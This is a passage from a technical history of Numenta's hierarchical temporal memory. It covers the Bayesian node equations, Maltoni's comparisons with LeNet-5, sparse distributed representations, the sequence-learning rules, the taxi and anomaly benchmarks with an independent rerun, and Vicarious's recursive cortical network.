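λ(g) = Σᵢ P(cᵢ | g) · yᵢ

The weight P(cᵢ | g) is the share of the group's appearances that cᵢ accounted for in training. George and Hawkins also allow the node to take the largest term instead of the sum. The resulting list of group ratings is the node's message to its parent.

This version treats every image as a still. For moving input, George and Hawkins treat each group as a Markov chain, which is a set of patterns with a fixed probability of passing from each one to the next. The node keeps a running score α for each coincidence within each group:

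αₜ(i, g) = yᵢ(t) · Σⱼ P(cᵢ follows cⱼ | g) · αₜ₋₁(j, g)

A pattern then scores highly only if it fits the current input and was likely to come next. The group's rating is the sum of its members' scores. The equation assumes a fixed tempo, so George and Hawkins proposed a separate timing mechanism for sequences that speed up or slow down.

### A worked example

Suppose two child nodes receive the left and right halves of a tiny picture. Each has learned two groups of patterns. "Upright" contains two patterns that were equally common in training, a vertical stroke on the left of the patch and a vertical stroke on the right. "Bar" contains only one, a horizontal stroke.

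Their parent has learned two objects, a gate and a flag. The gate is [upright, upright]. The flag is [upright, bar] half the time and [bar, upright] the other half, because it swung from one side of its pole to the other in the training films.

The left half of a new picture is fairly clear, and its child node rates the three strokes 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The right half is smudged and gets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The children send up these messages:

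- Left: upright = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and bar = 0.1
- Right: upright = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and bar = 0.4

The parent multiplies them to rate its three coincidences:

- [upright, upright] = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- [upright, bar] = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- [bar, upright] = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

The gate therefore scores 0.18 and the flag 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.135. If both objects are equally common, the probability that the picture shows a gate is 0.18 / 0.315, or 57%. The flag has the best single match but scores lower overall because its probability is spread over two arrangements.

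Now suppose a higher node, going by the rest of the scene, sends down odds of four to one in favour of a flag. The parent combines this message, π, with its own evidence:

belief(cᵢ) ∝ yᵢ · Σ_g P(cᵢ | g) · π(g)

This gives 0.036, 0.096 and 0.012 for the three coincidences, so the flag now leads 75% to 25%. The parent also sends each child a message that contains, for each of the child's groups, the sum of the parent's beliefs in the coincidences that include it. The chance that the smudge on the right is a bar is 0.096 / 0.144, or 67%. Without the parent's message, it would have been 38%.

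In George and Hawkins's equations, however, this feedback does not change the messages that travel up. It helps reinterpret the lower levels, for instance by showing which edges in a photograph belong to the recognised object. Maltoni notes that most practical results with HTM used the upward pass alone. This differed greatly from *On Intelligence*, where predictions flow down constantly and only surprises go up.

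### The match with the cortex

George and Hawkins assigned each equation to a layer of the neocortex. Cells in layer 4 would rate the coincidences, layers 2 and 3 would store the sequences, layer 5 would compute the beliefs, and layer 6 would send feedback to lower regions. They arranged the circuit to fit the known anatomy, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. But they also derived new predictions from the circuit, including that layers 2 and 3 contain two sets of pyramid-shaped neurons, only one of which receives feedback from higher regions. They said no experimental data yet supported or contradicted this.

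The mapping also covers only a node that has finished learning. George and Hawkins did not explain how neurons could carry out the learning, which their software did by dividing up a large table of counts. This is a serious gap because the theory's main attraction was a common learning algorithm.

George and Hawkins had more success in modelling an illusion. In a Kanizsa square, four notched discs suggest a square whose sides are mostly missing. They trained a network on ordinary rectangles and four kinds of object, then showed it a Kanizsa square, which it classified as a rectangle. A node covering one of the gaps received no input from below but did receive a signal from above for the missing edge. The signal was weaker when they disrupted the figure. Recordings from monkeys show a similar pattern: neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to the illusory edge later than neurons in the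 next area up. The experiment supports a role for feedback in vision, though other models that send expectations down a hierarchy could produce the same effect.

### Numenta's own tests

The first test came while *On Intelligence* was still in press. *Invariant Pattern Recognition using Bayesian Inference on Hierarchical Sequences*, by George and Hawkins, describes a three-level system trained on line drawings of 91 objects, with two examples of each. The system left out most of the theory. It ignored the order of patterns within a sequence and used no feedback, its second level learned with the help of category labels, and its top level counted votes. It recognised every training drawing. George and Hawkins showed examples of successes and failures on new drawings but gave no overall score. They wrote that using the full set of principles could "only improve the performance".

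Later tests partly supported this. George's Stanford thesis, *How the brain might work* (2008), introduced a harder problem called Pictures, with 48 categories of small black-and-white drawings. The test images were shifted, distorted and noisy versions of the training images. An early network that grouped patterns by time only at the first level scored 49%. George and Hawkins reached 72% with a network that also grouped them by time at higher levels. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training image, scored 35% with the same training.

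They also tested the network on sequences of four moving frames against a noisy background. Accuracy was up to 30% higher when the network used the order of the frames than when it averaged its answers over them. This was the best evidence that sequence memory itself helped, but they tried it only on line drawings and only at the first level of the tree.

To handle photographs, George and Hawkins replaced the learned patches at the first level with Gabor filters, which are hand-designed edge detectors, and put a nearest-neighbour classifier at the top. On Caltech-101, a standard set of photographs in 101 object categories, this network scored 50% with 15 training images per category and 62% with 30. They said they ran the test mainly to check that the network's accuracy was within the range of published results. A network for four categories reached 92% after its top level had seen more than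 10,000 training images.

### Maltoni's experiments in Bologna

Davide Maltoni, a pattern recognition researcher at the University of Bologna with no business ties to Numenta, rewrote the first HTM from scratch. His version scored 66.8% on Pictures, and Numenta's software scored 66.3% with its default settings. Both scores are below the 72% that George and Hawkins reported, perhaps because the settings differed.

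Maltoni then improved the grouping method, mainly by letting a coincidence belong to several groups. He compared the result with nearest neighbour, a multilayer perceptron (the standard neural network with one hidden layer) and the convolutional network LeNet-5. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors all over the image. Like HTM, LeNet-5 alternates layers that detect features with layers that ignore small shifts. But LeNet-5 has its tolerance for shifts built in and learns its features by backpropagation, whereas HTM learns both by storing patterns and counting.

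The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

| Task | Training images | HTM | LeNet-5 | Perceptron | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed digits, rotated and resized | 50 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| Printed digits, rotated and resized | 250 | 94.6 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Pictures, 8 categories | 100 | 84.2 | 55.3 | 44.4 | 33.7 |
| Pictures, 48 categories | 453 | 71.1 | 21.0 | failed to train | 23.3 |
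| Handwritten digits | 100 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 7,291 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

These are good results, and Maltoni took care to treat the other methods fairly. On the first two tasks, he trained them on the same shifted copies of the images as HTM. He also stopped training the two neural networks when they did best on the test images, which inflates their scores. HTM usually trained much faster, taking two minutes on the full Pictures problem where LeNet-5 took 77. With few examples and simple shapes, the first HTM was more data-efficient than the other methods.

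The advantage was largest on Pictures, the problem that HTM's inventor had designed. Pictures suited the method because its thin black-and-white lines produced fewer than 200 distinct patches at the first level, while the grey handwritten digits produced almost 4,500. Grouping by time also worked less well on the digits. Before Maltoni's improvements, consecutive patterns in a training sequence belonged to the same first-level group 43% of the time on average for Pictures, but 9% for the full set of handwritten digits.

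HTM no longer led on handwriting once there were 1,000 training images. Maltoni regained the lead by letting neighbouring nodes see overlapping parts of the image, which raised the score on the full set to 97.1%, close to an estimated human score of 97.5%. But training then took almost six hours, compared with 37 minutes for LeNet-5, and the trained system used about 80 times as much memory.

A simpler improvement came from imitating eye movements. Maltoni showed each test image five times, moving it by a pixel between showings, and used the probabilities from each showing as the starting probabilities for the next. This raised the score from 71.1% to 76.1% on Pictures and from 94.6% to 97.2% on the printed digits.

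### The problem of scale

Deep learning researchers soon took up a much larger test, the ImageNet competition, which used about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, a much bigger relative of LeNet-5. Its top five guesses missed the correct category for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The kind of network that HTM had beaten on small drawings won on photographs once it had enough data and computing power. Maltoni's results were sound but were a poor guide to which method would do best at scale.

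Maltoni had already named scalability as the most evident weakness of the first HTM. Before the improvements, the top node stored 1,381 coincidences after training on 50 printed digits, 2,811 after 100 and 7,377 after 250, or nearly 30 per image. On Pictures it stored about 82,600 coincidences from 116,000 training views, which made it close to a list of its training data. By contrast, LeNet-5 had about 51,000 weights for a ten-category problem, however many images it trained on.

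Maltoni traced the problem to how the higher levels encode patterns. Each coincidence stands for one whole arrangement, so 20 coincidences can represent only about 20 arrangements. If patterns could share units, 20 units could in principle represent 2²⁰ arrangements, or about a million. This is the appeal of sparse distributed representations, in which a few active units out of many represent each pattern, and similar patterns share some of those units.

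### The end of the design and the split

Numenta changed its algorithms in 2010, when Hawkins, Ahmad and Dubinsky published a new set built on sparse distributed representations. A few months later, Maltoni interpreted them as an attempt to overcome the scaling problem. This is an outsider's explanation, but it fits what George and Hawkins had conceded in 2009, that their model did not use such representations within a node and would need them for richer data.

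The old design was also hard to train a little at a time. If a lower node changed its groups, it invalidated everything the nodes above had learned, so the system could not easily keep learning as an animal does. Maltoni suggested building the groups as before, freezing them, and then adjusting the probabilities by backpropagation, a compromise that was already working for deep networks. Maltoni called the results of early trials interesting. Numenta instead moved to an algorithm that learns sequences.

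George left Numenta in 2010 and founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. The closest thing to a first-hand account is *Dileep George*, a short biography published by Astera, where he now heads AI research. It says he and Hawkins developed the theory of HTM and calls Vicarious his second company, but doesn't explain why he left Numenta.

The usual explanation of why Hawkins and George parted is second-hand. An online commentator who had followed Hawkins's work for years said that Hawkins wanted to concentrate on learning over time, while George wanted to get vision right first. The commentator warned that this might be badly wrong, because Numenta was rather secretive. The explanation fits what each of them did next, since Numenta's new algorithm learned sequences and Vicarious began with vision. That is only weak support for a quarrel, because two founders with different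 interests could also have parted on good terms.

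## Hierarchical temporal memory rebuilt as a sequence learner, 2009 to 2017

Numenta began work on a replacement for the first HTM in 2009 and released a description in November 2010. The replacement kept the name but changed nearly everything else. The first HTM was a tree of nodes that calculated probabilities, while the second is a layer of simulated neurons that learns which pattern tends to follow which. It learns from each input as it arrives, with no separate training phase. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) describes the change as trading a more transparent match with Bayesian probability for the benefits of sparse distributed representations.

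Numenta's *Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2011), a revised edition of the 2010 description, contains enough pseudocode for a programmer to build the system, but no test results. It lists radar, infrared, financial markets, weather, web traffic and text as possible inputs. Numenta published fuller evidence in two papers in 2016. Hawkins and Ahmad set out the theory in *Why neurons have thousands of synapses*, the research paper behind the blog post of the same name. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins tested the algorithm against competing ones in *Continuous Online Sequence Learning with an Unsupervised Neural Network Model*.

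### Sparse distributed representations

A sparse distributed representation, or SDR, is a long string of bits of which only a few are on. Numenta usually used 2,048 bits with 40 on, or about 2%.

Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, worked out what such codes can do. If w of n bits are on, there are C(n, w) possible codes, the number of ways to choose w things from n. With 2,048 bits and 40 of them on, there are 2.37 × 10⁸⁴, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Sparse codes therefore remove the limit that Maltoni had found in the first HTM.

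Two codes match if they share at least θ "on" bits. The chance that a random code matches a given one is:

P(match) = Σ C(w, b) · C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w), summed over b from θ to w

The first factor counts the ways to choose the b shared bits. The next counts the ways to place the other w − b bits where the given code has none.

Suppose a program should still recognise a code after noise has moved half of its 40 bits, so θ is 20. The largest term in the sum is the one for exactly 20 shared bits:

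C(40, 20) · C(2008, 20) / C(2048, 40) ≈ (1.4 × 10¹¹) · (4.2 × 10⁴⁷) / (2.37 × 10⁸⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

The remaining terms add only about 1%. Two random codes of this size share less than one bit on average, so an accidental overlap of 20 bits practically never happens. Small codes are much more prone to false matches. With 1,024 bits, 4 of them on and a threshold of 2, Ahmad and Hawkins put the chance of a false match at 1 in 14,587. For this reason, they warned users against judging HTM by toy problems.

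The formula assumes that the codes are random. Real inputs often resemble one another, and a good code is designed to give similar inputs overlapping bits. The tiny probabilities therefore show that the program will rarely confuse unrelated things, but not that it will correctly judge which similar things to treat as the same.

SDRs can also represent several predictions at once. A program can turn on every bit in any of the predicted codes, then check whether the next input falls within this union. In a network of 65,536 cells, Ahmad and Hawkins combined 80 patterns of 40 active cells and required 28 cells to match. The chance of a false match was still below 1 in 10²⁷. But if the union contains too many patterns, most of its bits are on and almost anything matches.

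### Encoders and the spatial pooler

The second HTM needs an encoder, a small program that turns data such as numbers or words into bits. For numbers, the usual encoder turns on a block of neighbouring bits and slides the block along as the number grows, so close numbers share bits and distant ones don't. A person designs the encoder for each type of data.

The spatial pooler then turns the encoder's output into an SDR with a fixed number of "on" bits. Struye and Latré (2020), in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction*, give a clear account of it with the default settings:

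1. Each of 2,048 columns connects to a random half of the input bits. Every connection has a "permanence" between 0 and 1, and it carries a signal only if the permanence is above 0.5.
2. Each column counts the "on" bits it receives through its working connections.
3. The 2% of columns with the highest counts become active. The rest stay off.
4. The winning columns learn by a Hebbian rule. They raise the permanence of connections to bits that were on and lower the others.

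Whether the encoder turns on 87 bits or 300, the output has about 40 active columns. Similar inputs tend to activate many of the same columns.

These columns correspond to minicolumns, but the anatomists' doubts about minicolumns matter little here because HTM requires only groups of cells that respond to the same input.

### Neurons that can be primed

Each column contains 32 cells that all receive the same input but connect differently to other cells in the layer. These connections sit on separate dendritic segments.

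In a real neuron, 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses that are active together can set off a local electrical spike in the dendrite. This spike raises the voltage of the cell body, but usually not enough to make the neuron fire. Hawkins and Ahmad proposed that a neuron in this state is predicting that it will soon fire, because it has recognised a pattern that usually comes just before it does. If its input then arrives, it fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and inhibits them. At about 20 synapses per pattern, a neuron with 6,000 synapses could recognise some 300 patterns.

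They used a similar formula to show how few synapses the neuron needs to recognise a pattern. Suppose 2,000 of 200,000 cells are active and a segment has 10 synapses, all to cells in the pattern. The chance that a random pattern activates all 10 is 9.8 × 10⁻²¹. If the segment has 20 synapses but still needs only 10 to be active, it can recognise the pattern even when half the cells it connects to are inactive. The paper gives the chance of error in this case as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, but its own formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still negligible.

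Physiologists have good evidence that the dendritic spikes occur. The idea that the cortex uses them to predict the next input is a hypothesis, and the software's success or failure is weak evidence for or against it.

### The activation and learning rules

The part of the program that learns sequences is called temporal memory. Cell i in column j becomes primed at time t if enough synapses on any one of its segments receive signals from active cells:

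πᵢⱼ(t) = 1 if some segment has more than θ connected synapses from cells active at time t, and 0 otherwise

Synapses on different segments don't add up. In Numenta's tests θ was 15.

When the next input arrives and the winning columns are known, the cells follow this rule:

- aᵢⱼ(t) = 1 if column j wins and the cell was primed at t − 1
- aᵢⱼ(t) = 1 if column j wins and none of its cells was primed at t − 1
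- aᵢⱼ(t) = 0 in all other cases

An expected input therefore activates only the primed cells, often one per column. An unexpected input activates whole columns, which Numenta calls bursting.

The network learns by changing the permanence c of each synapse on the segment that correctly primed a cell:

- Δc = +p⁺ if the cell at the other end was active at t − 1
- Δc = −p⁻ if it was not

If no cell in a winning column was primed, the network picks the cell with the best-matching segment and trains that segment. If no segment matches, it grows a new one on one of the column's least-used cells and connects it to cells that were active a moment before. When a segment primes its cell wrongly, the network weakens every synapse on that segment by a small amount, p⁻⁻.

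Cui and colleagues set p⁺ and p⁻ to 0.1 and p⁻⁻ to 0.01. New synapses start at 0.21 and have no effect until they exceed 0.5, which takes three reinforcements. This stops the network from acting on something that happened once by chance.

The rule is local, since each change depends only on the two cells and the segment between them. Cui and colleagues did not derive it from any overall measure of error and said that other formulas might work as well or better.

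### How the network keeps ABCD and XBCY apart

Numenta's standard example uses two sequences with the same middle, ABCD and XBCY. The letter after C depends on whether the sequence began with A or X, so a program that remembers only the current letter has to guess between D and Y.

At first every letter is unexpected, so whole columns burst. When B follows A, the network picks one cell in each of B's columns and connects it to the active A cells, forming a group labelled B′. When B follows X, no segment responds to X, so the network picks different cells in the same columns, labelled B″. C likewise ends up with two groups, C′ and C″.

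Once the network has learned both sequences, ABCD runs like this:

1. A arrives unexpectedly. All 32 cells in each of its 40 columns fire, and they prime B′.
2. B arrives. Its usual 40 columns win, but only the B′ cells fire. They prime C′.
3. C arrives and only C′ fires, which primes the cells for D.

If the sequence starts with X, the same columns become active for B and C, but the active cells within them are B″ and then C″, and C″ primes Y. The columns represent the letter, and which cells are active within them represents what came before it.

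If the network receives B and C with nothing before them, all of B's cells fire. These include B′ and B″, so they prime both C′ and C″. When C arrives, both groups fire and the network predicts D and Y together. If an unrelated letter arrives instead, its columns burst, and the amount of bursting measures how unexpected the letter was.

With 40 active columns and 32 cells in each, the network has 32⁴⁰ ways to represent the same letter in different contexts. The practical limit is the number of transitions it can store, which Hawkins and Ahmad estimated at about 320,000 for a network in which each cell recognises 200 patterns. They described the network as a memory of transitions because it contains no representation of a whole sequence or its length. *On Intelligence* had proposed that each region represents a whole sequence with a "name" that it passes upwards, but the second HTM has no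 equivalent in these tests.

### Tests on artificial sequences

Hawkins and Ahmad first tried the network on a stream of six-letter sequences mixed with random letters, where a perfect predictor could be right only 50% of the time. The network reached this limit after about 2,500 letters. A version with one cell per column could not tell contexts apart and reached only about 33%, which supports the theory's claim that the extra cells represent context.

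Cui and colleagues set up a harder contest. Their stream contained eight sequences with overlapping middles. After each came one random symbol drawn from 50,000, so nothing marked where a sequence began or ended. The network had to predict the last element. Its rivals were:

- LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and uses learned "gates" to decide what to keep.
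- A time-delay neural network, which receives a fixed number of past inputs at once.
- An extreme learning machine, a simple network that also sees a fixed number of past inputs and can update itself after each one.

HTM reached 100% accuracy after processing each element once. An LSTM retrained every 1,000 elements on the last 9,000 also reached 100%, but took longer. A continuously updated LSTM learned fastest at first but never quite reached 100%. The time-delay network reached it only when the researchers gave it exactly the right length of history, and the extreme learning machine never did.

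After 10,000 elements, Cui and colleagues swapped the endings of the sequences. HTM and the continuously updated LSTM recovered quickly. The other networks recovered slowly because their training data still contained thousands of elements with the old endings. This comparison favours any online learner over any system that retrains on a stored batch, but it gives HTM no particular advantage over an LSTM that also learns online.

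HTM also did well when each sequence had two or four possible endings. The LSTM handled two but failed with four, a result that depended heavily on the set-up. Cui and colleagues gave the LSTM a random list of 25 numbers for each symbol, so a prediction that averaged four possible endings could be close to none of them. They acknowledged that one output per symbol would solve the problem, but thought this impractical with so many symbols. Language models do use one output per symbol, and GPT-2, released in 2019, had 50,257 outputs.

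In another experiment, Cui and colleagues deleted part of each trained network. HTM lost no accuracy with up to 30% of its cells gone, while the LSTM and the extreme learning machine declined quickly. Hawkins and Ahmad found almost no effect up to about 40%. This robustness follows from the mathematics of SDRs and is a strength of HTM. But the comparison was uneven, because HTM had 65,536 cells and the LSTM had 20, so a 30% loss removed six LSTM units that each handled a large share of the computation. Cui and colleagues noted that network size matters, and that dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, might have helped the LSTM.

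HTM lost track of the context when a random symbol replaced one element inside a sequence, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. The LSTM did slightly better if it had trained with such noise, but worse if the noise appeared only after training. On the Reber grammar, a standard test with strings produced by a small set of rules, HTM scored 98.4% and the LSTM 100%. The LSTM also learned the grammar much faster than HTM, which approximated it by memorising example strings. HTM could learn sequences that required it to remember 100 steps, but the number of repetitions it needed rose in proportion to the length. This fits the way HTM learns, because each step's context must become stable before the next can build on it.

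### Predicting taxi demand in New York

The main real-world test used the number of taxi passengers in New York City, counted every half hour. Each program had to predict the count two and a half hours ahead. HTM and the LSTM also received the time of day and the day of the week. The test also included ARIMA, a standard statistical method for forecasting, and the echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the output weights.

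Cui and colleagues measured the error as the sum of all the misses divided by the sum of all the true counts:

error = Σ|y − ŷ| / Σ|y|

HTM's error was about 8.1% and the best LSTM's about 8.2%. ARIMA, the echo state network and the extreme learning machine had much larger errors. HTM used the same settings as in the artificial test, while the researchers had tuned the neural networks by hand.

They then altered the data from 1 April 2015 onwards, cutting weekday morning demand by 20% and raising late-evening demand by 20%. HTM's error returned to its earlier level in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer. This comparison also favours online learners, because the LSTMs retrained once a week on up to 6,000 past counts, almost 18 weeks of data, so the old pattern dominated their training for months.

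Hawkins saw the results as progress towards intelligent machines. In insideHPC's *Numenta Brings Brain Theory to Machine Learning in New Paper* (2016), he said that principles learned from the brain "will be essential" for creating them. The taxi result supports only the claim that HTM could match a small LSTM on one simple forecasting problem. Ahmad, Cui and Hawkins (2017), in *A cortical model for learning complex temporal structure in sensory streams*, described HTM's accuracy on real-world tasks as "on par with deep learning algorithms such as LSTM".

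### The independent rerun

Jakob Struye and Steven Latré, of the University of Antwerp, repeated the taxi test and found problems with the setup of both HTM and the LSTM. HTM's output stage had learned from counts that would not yet have been available at the time of the forecast, and the LSTM's inputs had been scaled using the whole data set, including future values. Fixing these leaks made little difference. A more serious fault was that the LSTM started predicting with an empty memory after each weekly retraining, which made its forecasts inaccurate for a while.

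HTM's training was also more complicated than "one pass" suggests. The spatial pooler went through the first 5,000 inputs five times before HTM made any forecasts. Struye and Latré assumed that someone had also tuned the encoders by hand.

They repaired the LSTM and searched widely for good settings. The table shows the errors from the 10,000th count on, both relative to a naive forecast that repeats the count from 24 hours earlier and as a percentage of average demand.

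| Predictor | Relative to naive forecast | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1.000 | 17.8 |
| HTM, as first published | 0.455 | 8.1 |
| LSTM, as first published | 0.461 | 8.2 |
| HTM, leak fixed | 0.460 | 8.2 |
| HTM, leak fixed, temporal memory off | 0.417 | 7.4 |
| LSTM, repaired and tuned | 0.304 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary network based on that LSTM | 0.305 | 5.4 |

The tuned LSTM's error was 27% lower than the best HTM's, or 32% lower on the measure Struye and Latré preferred, which starts earlier in the data. A smaller LSTM was slightly less accurate but ran in 50 seconds, compared with 72 for the fastest accurate HTM. Tuning HTM's settings did not help.

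The fifth row contains the most damaging result for Numenta. HTM became more accurate and almost four times as fast when Struye and Latré turned off temporal memory, the part that learns sequences and that the theory of the neuron describes. This left an encoder, a spatial pooler and a one-layer classifier that learns by reducing an error. The system was mostly reproducing past demand from similar times on similar days.

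The LSTM's memory was also unnecessary. The best version received the last 75 counts at once and cleared its state after every forecast, and an ordinary network without recurrent memory did equally well. Taxi demand depends so heavily on the time of day that it was a poor test of sequence learning for either model. Struye and Latré accepted that temporal memory might still be useful elsewhere.

They also withheld the time and day. The LSTM got only slightly worse, while HTM's error rose to nearly twice that of the naive forecast. This part was less fair to HTM because they ran it with temporal memory off, so it had only the current value to work from and could not detect whether demand was rising or falling.

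HTM did better on a second data set, hourly comments on Reddit, where traffic grew enormously over the years. An online learner should be good at handling such change. Without any special preparation, HTM had about half the error of a naive forecast, while an unmodified LSTM barely beat the naive forecast. But once Struye and Latré rescaled the data in short windows, the LSTM's error fell to 0.311, below HTM's 0.541. They found no case in which HTM was the better choice for forecasting a time series.

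Traffic researchers in Adelaide also compared HTM and LSTM, using counts of cars. *An evaluation of HTM and LSTM for short-term arterial traffic flow prediction* reports that testing more LSTM configurations, in both batch and online modes, produced better forecasts than earlier uses of LSTM. This suggests that a comparison with a lightly tuned LSTM is weak evidence of LSTM's limits.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

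Detecting anomalies seemed a more natural job for the second HTM than forecasting, because bursting columns already signal surprise. The basic anomaly score is the share of active columns that the network had not predicted:

s(t) = 1 − (active columns that were predicted) / (all active columns)

Some data are always unpredictable, so Numenta added a statistical step. The program compares the average of the last few prediction-error scores with the average and spread of the scores over a much longer period, and raises an alarm only if the recent average is very unlikely given that longer record. This step is not based on the cortex and could work with any other predictor.

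In 2015 Alexander Lavin and Subutai Ahmad of Numenta published the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a collection of 58 data files such as server loads, machine temperatures and the taxi counts. People had marked the anomalies. Around each one the benchmark places a window, and together the windows in a file cover a tenth of its length. A detector earns points for its first alarm in a window according to how early it comes:

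points = 2 / (1 + e⁵ʸ) − 1

Here y runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at its end. An alarm at the start earns 0.99 points, one halfway through earns 0.85, and one at the end earns nothing. A missed anomaly subtracts a full point, and in the standard version a false alarm subtracts up to 0.11. The total is rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 100 and one that never raises an alarm gets 0.

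Ahmad, Lavin and two colleagues published these scores in 2017:

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| HTM | 70.1 |
| CAD OSE, a contest entry | 69.9 |
| KNN CAD, a contest entry | 58.0 |
| Relative entropy | 54.6 |
| Twitter's detector | 47.1 |
| Etsy's Skyline | 35.7 |
| Bayesian change-point detection | 17.7 |
| Random alarms | 11.0 |

HTM came first and clearly beat detectors that large websites had built for their own use. But its lead over the best contest entry was negligible, and that entry was ahead when the scoring punished false alarms more heavily. The table includes no trained deep network. Numenta also chose the data, set the scoring rule and supplied the winning detector. That doesn't make the result false, but the benchmark rewards the qualities Numenta had designed for: raising alarms early, working without future data and needing no adjustment for each file.

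Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticized this benchmark and several others in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2021). They found that one line of code could solve many of the problems. They also found wrong labels, unrealistically frequent anomalies, and anomalies that tended to come near the end of a file. In the taxi data, for example, the benchmark marks five anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a snowstorm, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, among them Independence Day and Labor Day. They attributed the anomaly marked for the New York marathon to the clocks going back on the same day.

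A one-line solution chosen after looking at a file is easier to find than a detector that works on all 58 files without changes, so a defender of the benchmark could reasonably reject the charge of triviality. The labels are still a problem, because a detector that correctly flags Labor Day loses points for a false alarm. Differences of a few points between detectors therefore mean very little. HTM's score is fair evidence that it was a usable anomaly detector in 2017, but only weak evidence that it was the best.

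### Products and users

By 2011 Numenta had used the new algorithm to predict which page a website visitor would click next. Its main product was Grok, which monitored servers on Amazon's cloud and reported unusual behaviour. In 2013 Numenta released its software platform, NuPIC, under an open-source licence.

According to Data Science Central, Numenta recommended the software for tracking truck fleets, detecting unusual behaviour on trading floors, predicting machine failures and forecasting each customer's energy demand. These examples of what the software could do don't show that many companies relied on it. They are modest compared with the machines promised in *On Intelligence*, although a server monitor does fit Hawkins's forecast that intelligent machines would sit in racks and monitor systems.

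In 2015 Numenta licensed Grok to another company, which continued to sell it for managing computer systems. Cortical.io, a company in Vienna, used SDRs to represent the meanings of words. Outside developers later continued work on the HTM code under the name htm.core. Struye and Latré found that research on HTM had concentrated on detecting anomalies and recognising patterns, and considered HTM a competent tool for both.

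### What the second HTM lacked

The hierarchical temporal memory in these tests had no hierarchy. According to the 2011 document, a hierarchy should help because a system that has learned edges and curves can reuse them in every new object, which saves time and memory. But the software Cui and colleagues tested was a single layer with no feedback from above. Hawkins and Ahmad proposed that feedback would prime the cells of a whole sequence at once, but they left it out of their main simulation. For later work, Cui and colleagues proposed a hierarchy working at several speeds, which they suggested could fix the sensitivity to noise within sequences.

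The lack of learned encodings was just as limiting. Deep networks learn which features of a picture or a sound matter. The spatial pooler adjusts its connections, but it starts from bits that a designer has arranged so that similar things have similar patterns. This is easy for temperatures and times of day, but for photographs or speech, deciding what counts as similar is most of the problem. Struye and Latré knew of no general encoder for audio. HTM did not learn Cortical.io's codes for words either, since they came from a separate analysis of large amounts of text.

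Some of the obstacles were social. Mnatzaganian, Fokoué and Kudithipudi (2016), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Hierarchical Temporal Memory's Spatial Pooler*, blamed HTM's limited use on an algorithm that kept changing and on the lack of a formal mathematical model. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2017), a blog post about the paper by Cui and colleagues, raises the possibility that Numenta's work had less scrutiny because Numenta published outside the usual machine learning conferences. More scrutiny would probably have exposed the faults in the taxi test sooner, but the system would still have been missing parts.

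Cui and colleagues had tested HTM only on streams of single numbers or symbols, and wrote that whether it could handle speech or video "remains to be determined". Neither of the 2016 papers contains a result on a standard test of image recognition, speech or translation. That year, Google began moving its public translation service to a large network built from LSTMs.

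## How Vicarious's recursive cortical network works

Vicarious kept the first HTM's probabilistic approach but rebuilt the model. Each node of the first HTM sorted its input into one known pattern or another, so the system had no good way to represent two overlapping objects. In the recursive cortical network, or RCN, every part of every object is a separate variable that can be on or off, and several can be on in the same place. Dileep George and eleven colleagues described RCN in the 2017 *Science* paper *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Their best-known use of it was reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites show visitors to keep programs out.

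*Method and apparatus for recognizing objects visually using a recursive cortical network* (George, Kansky and colleagues, 2016), a patent filed in 2013, describes an earlier version of the network. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest equations.

### Outlines and surfaces

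RCN describes the outline of an object separately from its colour and texture. The surface part of the model is a grid of patches, each with an appearance. Two neighbouring patches must look the same unless an edge runs between them. If a and b are the appearances of the two patches, and e is 1 where there is an edge and 0 where there isn't, the rule is:

- f(a, b, e) = 0 if a = b and e = 0
- f(a, b, e) = −c if a ≠ b and e = 1
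- f(a, b, e) = −∞ in all other cases

These values are logarithms of unscaled probabilities, so 0 means no penalty and −∞ means impossible. The constant c adds a penalty for each edge, which makes the model less likely to detect edges everywhere.

Once the model has learned an outline, it can recognise the shape whatever fills it. In the commentary *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019), George gives the example of a banana made of blankets.

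### Parts that move together

The outline part is a hierarchy that alternates between features and pools. A feature is a combination of parts that must all be present, such as the two strokes of a corner. Each part is a pool, which is a set of variants of one stroke, usually in slightly different positions. When a pool is on, exactly one of its variants is on.

Pools let a shape stretch and bend, but they also allow combinations that break it. In the patent's example, a corner is made from a vertical line in one of three positions and a horizontal line in one of three positions. The nine possible combinations include a T-junction and lines that don't touch. RCN adds lateral connections between the pools to specify which variants fit together. In this example, three connections leave only the three combinations that form a proper corner.

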